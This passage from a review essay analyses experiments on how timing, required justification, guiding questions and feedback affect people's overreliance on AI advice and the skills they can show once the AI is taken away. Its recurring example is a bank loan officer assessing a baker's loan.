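The group on a schedule should show whether writing mattered or whether a delay would have worked as well. In this group, 60 people received the writing mode, in which the chatbot would write for them, before handing in their essays. By then, only 22 of them had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. So the two groups differed in what people had written when they received the writing mode.

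The two groups differed much less in performance. They spent about the same time on their essays and reported similar effort. The people on a schedule noticed slightly more flaws, if anything, and fully identified just as many. The writing group was better at naming flaws, 90% against 84%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The remaining differences are that people who had to write first sent more messages and judged the passages about three minutes faster.

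Even those three minutes may not be due to the writing. The researchers randomly assigned people to the other three groups, but recruited the scheduled group later and separately. The two sets of people were similar in characteristics such as age and education, but they could have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they work through online studies.

A second problem was that 34 of the 94 people on a schedule never got the writing mode, compared with 9 of 107 in the other group. For 14 of the 34, the cause was a software fault that stopped the timer from replaying scheduled events after 20 minutes. Another 12 finished before their unlock time, and 8 had been paired with someone who never unlocked the chatbot. People on a schedule also saw a progress ring that copied someone else's progress, which must have confused anyone who hadn't written anything.

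The comparison with the standard chatbot group has a different weakness, because that group never had the tutor. The group that had to write first sent 81% of its messages to the tutor, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing mode ever sent that mode a request. The write-first group may have copied less and named flaws better because its members had spent half an hour with a tutor, and the unlocking rule may have contributed little.

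### Early and late help

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied only two things, when the AI was available and how much time people had. Their 393 participants played city councillors. A company that had contaminated the water supply offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

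Participants had seven documents of varying quality, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Half the groups had 10 minutes and half had 30. Depending on their group, participants could use a chatbot with access to all seven documents for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

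| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The overall reversal is very unlikely to be chance, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly. It is therefore safer to say that people who started with the AI gained little from the extra 20 minutes than that the AI made their essays worse. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a stronger one might well raise the scores of people who start with it.

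The most useful comparison is between people who had early and late access to the chatbot in a 30-minute task. Both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without, but the early group seems to have done less with its time alone. Compared with people who had the same access but only 10 minutes in total, people with early access made just 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those with late access made 1.8 more. People who started with the chatbot also went back to fewer documents while writing, even though most had used it only to check facts or summarise. Zhi and colleagues think people stop looking once a first summary has fixed their idea of what matters.

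Memory followed a similar pattern. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot scored 2.99 out of 7 when asked to recall the documents' main points, those who got it late scored 2.56, and those who had it throughout scored 2.03. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with when they had the chatbot, so they do not seem to have noticed an effect.

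One advantage of late access over having no AI was that people's arguments were less one-sided. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer. With 30 minutes, the gap was 4.41 for people who worked alone and 3.42 for people with late access, although both made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added, on average, about two arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The research on accountability found that people who commit to a view tend to defend it, and using an AI afterwards can apparently reduce that tendency.

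Among the people given 10 minutes, many of those who had the chatbot for only about the last three hardly used it, and their essays were the worst of all. This is a warning for the bank, because a loan officer with 40 files to clear by five o'clock is more like them than like the people who had half an hour.

### Three ideas of one's own

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a health claim, such as that urinating on a jellyfish sting can make it worse, and asked for as many supporting ideas as possible. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The rest had to write and save three ideas of their own before they could use it.

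People who wrote first ended up with 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, but the numbers varied so much between individuals that the difference could be chance. Their ideas were no more diverse, but they overlapped less with the AI's, which Qin and colleagues take as a sign of originality. However, these participants had saved three ideas before consulting the AI and could not have copied those from it, so their overlap would probably have been lower even if writing first had no effect on their later thinking.

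The effects on people's feelings about the work were clearer. On seven-point scales, those who wrote first rated their sense of ownership at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for those who started with the AI, and their sense of being in charge at 4.4, compared with 3.4. They also felt more creative. People who started with the AI felt less creative after the task than before it, and one said that its speed made it seem pointless to put in any thought. These feelings could matter at work, since people may take more care over decisions they see as their own. But the experiment didn't test that, or whether the ideas were good, and participants didn't have to worry about whether their ideas were true.

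The experiment also had no group that waited without writing, so it can't separate the effect of people writing something in their own words from the effect of the delay that writing caused.

### Delay, commitment or words

The designs combine these elements in different ways.

| Design | Wait for the AI's full help | Commits to an answer first | Writes in own words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds | No | No |
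| On demand (Buçinca and colleagues) | Up to the user | Not required | No |
| Update (Buçinca and colleagues) | Until she answers | Yes, from menus | No |
| Late access (Zhi and colleagues) | Two-thirds of the task | Not required | Not required |
| Three ideas first (Qin and colleagues) | Until she saves them | No, the claim was given | Yes |
| Unlocked by writing (Su and colleagues) | Until the draft qualifies | Yes | Yes |
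| Unlocked on a schedule (Su and colleagues) | Same schedule | Not required | Not required |

A delay before the AI answers probably helps only if people have something to do during it. In the essay experiments, people could read documents and work on a draft while they waited, whereas a user watching a loading screen has nothing to do. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no detectable increase in users' approval of chatbot answers that took longer, and found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions. It measured approval and use rather than judgement, so an idle wait might still improve someone's judgement, but a bank that relied on one would annoy its staff for an uncertain benefit.

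There is better evidence for forming a view before the AI offers one. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they saw the summary first. When people had already formed an opinion from the reviews, the summary often didn't change it. Forming an opinion first protects people against a misleading summary, but it presumably makes them just as slow to accept a good one. In the carbohydrate experiment, too, people seem to have followed less of the AI's good advice as well as less of its bad advice.

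The case for having users put their thoughts into words is the weakest of the three so far. Only Su and colleagues compared people who had to write something with people who had a similar delay, and the writing gained them about three minutes and no accuracy. Perhaps a position and one argument are too little to make a difference. It may also be that writing an essay makes everyone put their thoughts into words eventually, so a rule about when they do it adds little. A loan decision would be a fairer test because the officer could otherwise make it without writing anything.

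Such a test would randomly assign officers to see the recommendation at once, to see it after a fixed wait, to click on their own decision first, or to write a reason for that decision first. The last three groups would have to spend about the same time on each file, and all four would have to use the same AI. In the carbohydrate experiment, forcing reduced overreliance by about 0.36 standard deviations. If clicking on a decision first had an effect of that size and writing a reason increased it by half, the test would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two averages.

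## Experiments in which users must justify accepting or rejecting AI advice

When justification is required, the loan officer reads the AI's recommendation and then explains her decision. In the most direct experiment so far, people made much better decisions when they had to give reasons, even though many of the reasons they wrote barely counted as reasons. This result contrasts with much of the psychology, which suggests that just after the recommendation is a poor time to ask. The officer can copy the AI's reason, and people who defend a position tend to become more convinced of it.

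### Eight suggestions, four of them bad

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran their experiment during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then read each proposal and suggested eight revisions. The researchers had set it up to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, each flawed in a different way:

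- One recommended a theory that the model had made up or misapplied, with references to publications that don't exist.
- One recommended a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal.
- One drew a conclusion from the possible results that didn't follow logically.
- One moved the student's main hypothesis behind a long background section, which is the wrong structure for a short proposal.

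Tao checked 152 of the suggestions by hand, and 147 were as intended. The five exceptions were all meant to be sound.

Students saw the eight suggestions together, with the usual note that AI can make mistakes. One group marked each suggestion as accepted or rejected. Another group did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision, so accepting a suggestion took as much typing as rejecting one. The model then rewrote the students' proposals using the suggestions they had accepted.

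| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 | 64 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted (overreliance) | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (underreliance) | 19% | 14% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Correct decisions, of 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Having to write reasons cut students' overreliance by 24 percentage points. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though that difference could be chance. In the carbohydrate experiment, by contrast, people who became better at resisting bad advice seem to have rejected more good advice too.

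Tao and colleagues tested the pattern with a statistical model that works in odds, meaning the number of acceptances for each rejection. They estimated that having to write reasons multiplied a student's odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by 0.27 and the odds of accepting a sound one by 1.49. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.18, which is the interaction estimate. If writing reasons had only made students warier of AI, it would have cut both odds in the same proportion, and the estimate would have been close to 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (The percentages in the table give a milder figure of about 0.26. The model estimates the change for an individual student, and averaging over students who differ a lot makes such ratios look weaker.)

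Students accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often when they had to justify their decisions. The evidence is strongest for the invented theory (p = 0.002) and the misplaced hypothesis (p = 0.006), and somewhat weaker for the irrelevant data source (p = 0.017) and the faulty conclusion (p = 0.026). The researchers didn't compare the four drops with one another, so these p-values don't show that required justification works better against some flaws than others. The drop across all four is still encouraging, because the flaws take different knowledge to spot. A student needs some knowledge of the literature to doubt a theory, but only needs to remember her own project to see that a data source is irrelevant.

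It is less certain that writing reasons reduces wholesale acceptance. Students who wrote reasons were half as likely to accept all eight suggestions, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A third group of 62 students used a design closer to commercial AI tools, which first let them choose to accept everything, reject everything or accept some. Of these, 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who had to click on each suggestion separately. (A software fault stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers used only the first choice.) Requiring extra clicks alone apparently had very little effect on wholesale acceptance.

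The improvement came only partly from fewer students accepting every suggestion. Excluding those students, acceptance of flawed suggestions was roughly 49% among students who only clicked and 30% among those who also wrote reasons, as estimated from the averages. The two remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable, because the writing requirement may have changed which students accepted everything. But the gap suggests that writing reasons also helped students who would have been selective anyway.

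### What the students wrote

Tao and colleagues read all 256 reasons that students gave for accepting or rejecting the flawed suggestions. For every type of flaw, students often justified accepting the suggestion with vague approval. They wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", which would fit almost any suggestion about any proposal.

Others applied a general rule of thumb without checking whether it suited the case. One student accepted the invented theory with the words "extra evidence always nice". Ten accepted the irrelevant data source because they believed more data, or a wider scope, would make a study stronger. This is often true, and it probably sounds like good methodology to data science students, but irrelevant data doesn't strengthen a study.

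Students who accepted the misplaced hypothesis often justified their choice with the reasons given in the AI's suggestion. Seven repeated the claim that the new structure would improve the flow or readability, without asking whether it suited a short proposal.

Students who accepted all eight suggestions sometimes pasted the same few words into several justification boxes, and some who rejected flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" for every one. They were probably avoiding the work of explaining their choices, although a student could honestly think that four suggestions were unnecessary.

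Students gave better reasons for rejecting bad suggestions, but how much better depended on the flaw. For the faulty conclusion, 22 students pointed out the error in logic, far more than gave any other reason. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a possible factual error. One of these students had tried to look the theory up, couldn't verify it, and thought the journal's name sounded made up. Others noticed that the theory contradicted what they knew about learning, or said they would need to read more before believing it.

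A larger group of 24 students rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked why anyone would offer evidence against their own side. Tao and colleagues point out that this is a bad habit in academic writing, where writers are supposed to address evidence against their argument. The same reasoning would also have led these students to reject a real theory.

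Those 18 decisions count as successes in the experiment. But the people who made them gave only one reason for rejecting the invented theory, and that reason would not have applied if the theory had supported their argument. The six made-up precedents that lawyers filed presumably did support their argument, since lawyers normally cite cases that help their client. So the lower acceptance of the invented theory probably overstates how well requiring justification would protect people against fabrications they would like to be true.

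### Better decisions behind poor reasons

Writing a vague approval such as "worth adding" probably didn't improve students' judgement in many cases. Students in the writing group still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and the vague approvals appeared among these acceptances. The average improved because other students, or the same students on other suggestions, rejected more.

Even so, some good decisions came with very little explanation, such as "I don't need it". A student might reread her second paragraph, realise that a national dataset has nothing to do with it, and see no point in explaining this. Tao and colleagues accept that such replies could reflect careful evaluation. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also suggest that even a long reason can be a poor record of how someone decided.

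The requirement may also have helped before students wrote anything, because they could see the empty box next to a suggestion and knew while reading it that they would have to comment. Research on accountability found that people think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. The students were hardly accountable to anyone, since their answers were anonymous and ungraded, but having to satisfy themselves may have been enough.

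Another possibility is that the boxes made students suspicious, since being asked to justify a decision hints that there is something to get wrong. Tao and colleagues think suspicion alone would have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too. Their argument rules out a general distrust of AI, but students who suspected that some of the advice was bad may have looked for errors, and those able to spot them would have been better at telling good advice from bad. Simply telling students to expect errors might have achieved part of the same effect without any writing.

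Tao and colleagues analysed only the reasons given for flawed suggestions, so nobody knows whether students who accepted sound suggestions gave vague reasons such as "worth adding" just as often. If they did, a teacher or manager could not tell from a vague reason whether the decision was right.

### How far the result might carry

Half of the AI's suggestions were flawed, far more than students would meet in normal use. Tao and colleagues chose this proportion so that they could see differences within a single class, and they warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour. The proportion may also have affected how well the boxes worked. A student who has found one absurd suggestion has good reason to examine the next, unlike a loan officer whose AI has been right forty times in a row. Preventing each error also takes more effort when errors are rarer. The eight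 reasons each student wrote prevented about one bad acceptance, but if only one suggestion in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, students would have to write about 42 reasons to prevent one.

The experiment lasted one session, and the requirement could lose its effect as people get used to it. De Jong (2026) worries in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people who meet the same prompt repeatedly will learn to answer it without thinking. But the students were ungraded and had little incentive to write good reasons, so the effect might be larger when something depends on the decision.

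Tao and colleagues also did not separate the effect of writing from that of time. Among students who accepted every suggestion, the median time spent on the decisions was 53 seconds for those who only clicked and 123 seconds for those who also wrote reasons. Among students who did not accept everything, the medians were 121 and 297 seconds. Students who wrote had the suggestions in front of them for more than twice as long, and some of the benefit may have come from that alone. More time was clearly not sufficient, though, since the students who wrote eight reasons and accepted everything took about as long as the selective students who wrote nothing.

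Tao and colleagues showed that giving reasons worked better than clicking eight times. They conclude that having to put one's reasoning into words made the difference, but their evidence doesn't establish this. As they acknowledge, they would need a group that spent the same time writing something that involved no evaluation, such as a summary of each suggestion. The essay experiment by Su and colleagues did include a group with a similar delay, and writing first had no clear advantage in accuracy.

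Nobody assessed whether the students learned anything or whether their revised proposals were better. Students who knew more about learning theory were also better placed to recognise a made-up theory, so requiring justification may mostly help people who already know the subject. The exercise was anonymous, so the researchers had no measure of prior knowledge to check this.

The students' task was probably easier than the loan officer's, because most of them were judging advice about something they had just written. Although 46% had used AI while drafting, only a few had used it to generate text. They knew what they wanted their proposal to do and could tell when a suggestion didn't fit. The loan officer would have this advantage only if she had read the baker's file first.

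Some instructors in Australia already ask for more writing than Tao and colleagues did, having students keep a log that justifies each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. For eight suggestions, that would be at least 400 words, while the average proposal in the experiment was 359 words. The students in the experiment improved their decisions by writing much shorter reasons, so it is far from clear that longer ones would improve them further.

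### Showing people more

Instead of asking users to write justifications, designers could present the AI's advice in richer ways. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on such presentations, with advice from an AI that used several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad.

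Across the whole experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, people accepted about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice, a discrimination of 11 points. That is much closer to the 16 points of the students who only clicked than to the 45 points of those who gave reasons. The comparison is loose because the tasks and people were different, but it suggests that people can have plenty of information and still not use it to judge the advice.

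### Two questions about an AI's plan

The students were, in effect, answering the question "Why?" in their text boxes, and a more specific question might work better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two questions in an experiment with 214 people who reviewed AI writing. Many AI tools now show a plan of their steps before or alongside the finished work. At the bank, the plan might begin with comparing the bakery's income over the past two years. If a step is wrong, everything built on it may be wrong too, even if the final memo reads well.

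Participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, starting with a simple library notice as a warm-up. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. The plan for analysing customer reviews had a wrong step, the one for reorganising council meeting minutes left out a necessary step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Everyone then had to write feedback on the plan and draft, and could earn a bonus if the feedback was good. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback that accepted a draft containing an error as overreliance.

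Before writing feedback, one group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the group asked "what if". The difference between these groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two questions have different effects than that either one is better than no question. Even the "Proceed" group had to write an evaluation, which is a demanding form of cognitive friction, so the questions may have had little further effect.

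Answering both questions didn't reduce overreliance any more than answering one. People who answered both rated the questions as more helpful than people who answered only one did, and as more mentally demanding than people asked only about assumptions did. Overall workload hardly differed among the four groups. If the effort of answering were what reduced overreliance, answering both questions should have reduced it most.

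In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often led participants to return to the source documents, including some they had ignored. One participant had skimmed the analysis of customer reviews without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, this person returned to a step in the plan and realised the AI had assumed access to information the documents didn't contain.

The design of the questions is a reason to be careful with these results. People could answer the question about assumptions by choosing from a list of options that GPT-4o had written to fit each step, and the "what if" question followed a fixed template. The list may have pointed people towards the error, in which case they benefited from a hint rather than from better thinking.

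The groups also ended up different sizes, with 60 people finishing in the group with no question and only 45 in the group asked about assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants in rotation, so the groups should have started out about equal, and about a quarter of the assumptions group must have dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who remained would have looked more careful even if the question had no effect. However, 59 people finished in the group that answered both questions, so the amount of work alone doesn't explain the dropouts.

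The paper's two analyses of accuracy also contradict each other. In the simple comparison, people asked about assumptions judged the drafts most accurately. In a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, against 52% for people who answered no question and 58% for those asked "what if". Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The model's outcome is most likely reversed, with errors counted as correct answers, since the model also shows people doing better on the drafts with errors, while the simple comparison shows them doing worse. If so, the adjusted results also support asking about assumptions, but only a corrected analysis could settle this.

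### Explanations with parts missing

Another way to make people put in effort is to give them only part of the AI's explanation and let them work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested these partial explanations in two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). Partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did.

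Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a likely reason in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain from it. In their five experiments, with 731 people in total, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and whether people were paid for being right. By this account, an explanation helps if it makes mistakes easier to find, but some people will not look for mistakes if missing parts of the explanation make them harder to find.

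This fits de Jong's report that people in the partial-explanation studies engaged with the task when they felt able to reason it out alone and otherwise relied on the AI. A harder puzzle would then least help the people who most need help. De Jong also reports that need for cognition made a difference similar to the one Buçinca and colleagues found. That may not hold everywhere, since Cau and Spano's study of AI-assisted loan decisions found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with high and low need for cognition.

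### The question or the effort

These experiments suggest that the type of question matters more than the amount of effort, although no experiment has yet varied the two independently. Clicking on suggestions one by one took more effort than accepting them all together, but about as many students accepted everything. Answering two questions about a plan worked no better than answering one. People who had to reconstruct an explanation relied on bad advice more than people who could read the full explanation. In the students' experiment, a few words per decision were associated with a large improvement. Some effort seems necessary, but beyond that, what people think about is probably more important.

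The baker's loan shows how two questions of similar difficulty could have different effects. If the officer is asked what would happen were the income comparison wrong, she can answer, correctly and without opening the file, that the recommendation might change. If she is asked what the recommendation assumes, she would have to name something like "that last year was a normal year". The obvious next step is to check that assumption in the file, where she would find the burst pipe.

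Tao and colleagues recommend something similar for students: prompts that specify what to examine and what evidence to look for before accepting a suggestion. When students were asked only for their reasons, they mostly did not examine where the invented theory came from. A student who wants to accept the theory can answer "Why?" with "stronger evidence", but a box for where she checked that the theory exists would be harder to fill in.

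## Experiments on what users understand once the AI is gone

To test whether people understood a case they decided with AI advice, researchers take the AI away and set them a similar problem. A good decision about the advice doesn't show understanding, because the AI may simply have been right. The students who had to justify their decisions about AI suggestions chose better, but nobody tested what they could do afterwards without suggestions.

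Companies rarely collect this kind of evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that their records show people using the skills they already have, but not whether anyone is forming new ones. Experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but only on a much smaller scale.

### What people lose when the AI gives the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, which recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,058. In two of them, people practised fractions, and about half could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solution to each problem, so a user only had to type "answer?" to get it. After about ten minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The third experiment used the same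 procedure with reading questions from a university entrance test.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so skipping is a fair measure of whether people were willing to try. It may be less informative about work, where people can't just skip a task.

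The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had help, so the weakest people were removed from the first group but stayed in the second. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people using three easy problems that everyone did before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

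In the second experiment, most of the damage was among the 61% of participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may exist because weaker participants were more likely to ask for answers. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, which counts against that explanation, but those problems are a crude measure of ability.

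The people who copied answers missed the practice that those working alone got from 11 or 12 fraction problems. They probably didn't lose a skill they already had in those ten minutes. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort than it's worth.

The loss can be larger when people are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower on average (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing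 questions to the AI.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had to fix three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. This is a concern for employers who expect staff to catch the AI's mistakes, because the programmers with AI had less practice at finding and fixing errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

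| How they used the AI | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

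The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the individual scores mean little, but the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is clear. The better scorers mostly asked the AI for explanations and read them, which also takes thought, rather than writing their own. By contrast, nine people who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than nine who pasted it but did no better on the quiz.

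Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first trial run, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, but some of the "unassisted" scores may still reflect it.

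Access to AI may not always reduce what people learn. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 people in Britain. Those who practised with an ordinary assistant later solved 62% of the test problems alone, compared with 65% for those who never had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This assistant offered only guidance unless users explicitly asked for more, and just 39% ever asked for a complete answer. The results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the margin of error includes a loss of 6 points.

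### Explaining, arguing and taking hints

If being given answers is the problem, a chatbot could make its users do more of the work. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested three ways of doing this on 85 people, most of them students at European universities. Each participant used one of four chatbots for two tasks, in either order: learning an academic concept and solving a puzzle about weighing coins.

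- The ordinary chatbot gave a full answer straight away.
- The "future-self explanations" chatbot answered, then asked users to explain what they had understood. It corrected their explanation and asked again if something was missing. (Despite the name, users explained things to the chatbot and didn't have to imagine a future self.)
- The "contrastive learning" chatbot raised counterarguments or tempting wrong alternatives and asked questions about them, which users were free to ignore.
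- The "guided hints" chatbot led users through the problem in steps and kept back the solution unless they pressed a button for it.

After each task, participants rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better each group's graded answers were than those of the ordinary chatbot's users. The p-values are adjusted for three comparisons per task.

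| | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Future-self explanations | 0.74 (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Contrastive learning | 0.32 (p = 0.970) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.254) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

Only guided hints on the puzzle made a statistically significant difference. Explaining came close to significance on both tasks, and all six differences favour the more demanding chatbots. With about 21 people per group, the experiment may well have missed real benefits, and it is too small to rank the three designs. Hints did better than explaining on the puzzle and slightly worse on the concept, but either gap could be due to chance.

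The ordinary chatbot had other disadvantages. Only the other three had buttons for producing summaries and quizzes, and self-quizzing helps people remember. Time spent may also have affected the results. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who explained finished the concept task significantly faster than users of the ordinary chatbot. But in their statistics, the time difference has the same sign as the differences in grades and number of messages, which were both higher for the group that explained, so these people probably took longer.

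Participants also did less of the extra work than planned. Those asked to explain wrote roughly one explanation per task, and some didn't realise that the request was addressed to them. The group given contrastive questions answered about a third of them. If a larger experiment confirmed a benefit from so little explaining, that would be encouraging.

Participants don't seem to have minded the extra effort much. Eleftheriou and colleagues write in their summary that explaining increased workload, but the four groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.65), and on the puzzle the averages ranged only from 2.90 to 3.02. Contrastive learning had the study's highest average rating for mental demand (4.85) and its lowest for frustration (2.00). Designers would want that combination, but the paper reports no significance test for either scale. It also emphasizes that people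 who exchanged more messages with the hints chatbot tended to report less frustration, but the correlation is only −0.32, which could easily arise by chance in a group of that size.

This is a fairly undemanding test of what people can do without AI, because participants answered questions about the concept and puzzle they had just discussed and didn't have to solve a new puzzle alone.

### Explaining code before it appears

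Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, did test people on new problems. They invented seven ways to make novice programmers work on code that an AI had written for them, and then gave the novices similar tasks to do without AI. Some of the techniques required little explanation, such as retyping the code, putting its scrambled lines in order or finding errors the AI had planted. Three are more relevant here:

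- In "explain before usage", learners had to answer questions about parts of the code before they could use it.
- In "trace and predict", they followed the program line by line and predicted the values it would produce.
- In "lead and reveal", the AI asked what the next step should do and why, and revealed the matching line of code only after they had answered.

The first study divided 82 people among the seven techniques and an ordinary version, or about ten people each, which is too few to rank the techniques reliably. Kazemitabaar and colleagues judged that tracing and "lead and reveal" best balanced learning and effort, so they improved both and tested them with 42 more people. Learners who used "lead and reveal" judged their own abilities more accurately than those who used tracing or the ordinary version, with no increase in cognitive load.

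This is the best result for explaining in any of these experiments, but it comes from a particular kind of explaining, in which learners had to say what should come next before they knew, and then immediately saw whether the AI's code matched. Answering questions about finished code is much closer to required justification, but the researchers didn't take that technique any further. "Lead and reveal" also breaks the problem into steps, as guided hints do, so the result can't be attributed to explaining alone.

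### Showing people how much they handed over

Maier and colleagues tested a form of metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking, that required no writing from participants. After each of ten practice problems, some people saw a short note, written by a language model, about how they had just used the assistant. It described what they had asked for, explained how that affected the practice they got, and pointed out something to notice about their own understanding, such as the difference between following a worked solution and producing one. A bar showed how much of the work the assistant had done. The researchers told the model never to praise people or advise them to use the AI less, because they wanted to see what people would choose, not whether they would obey.

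Other participants got an effort-based reward instead. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the notes and the reward.

| | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone | Effort during practice, of 9 |
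|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% | 7.6 |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% | 7.6 |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% | 7.2 |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 58% | 7.8 |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% | 7.5 |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, p = 0.026). It also raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about half (odds ratio 1.51, p = 0.030), so people who got feedback solved about 5 percentage points more of the test.

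The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, so they could legitimately use one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided tests would double both p-values and push them just over the 0.05 threshold. The people who got feedback also did no better than those who had never had AI, so at best the feedback protected what people would have learned by practising alone.

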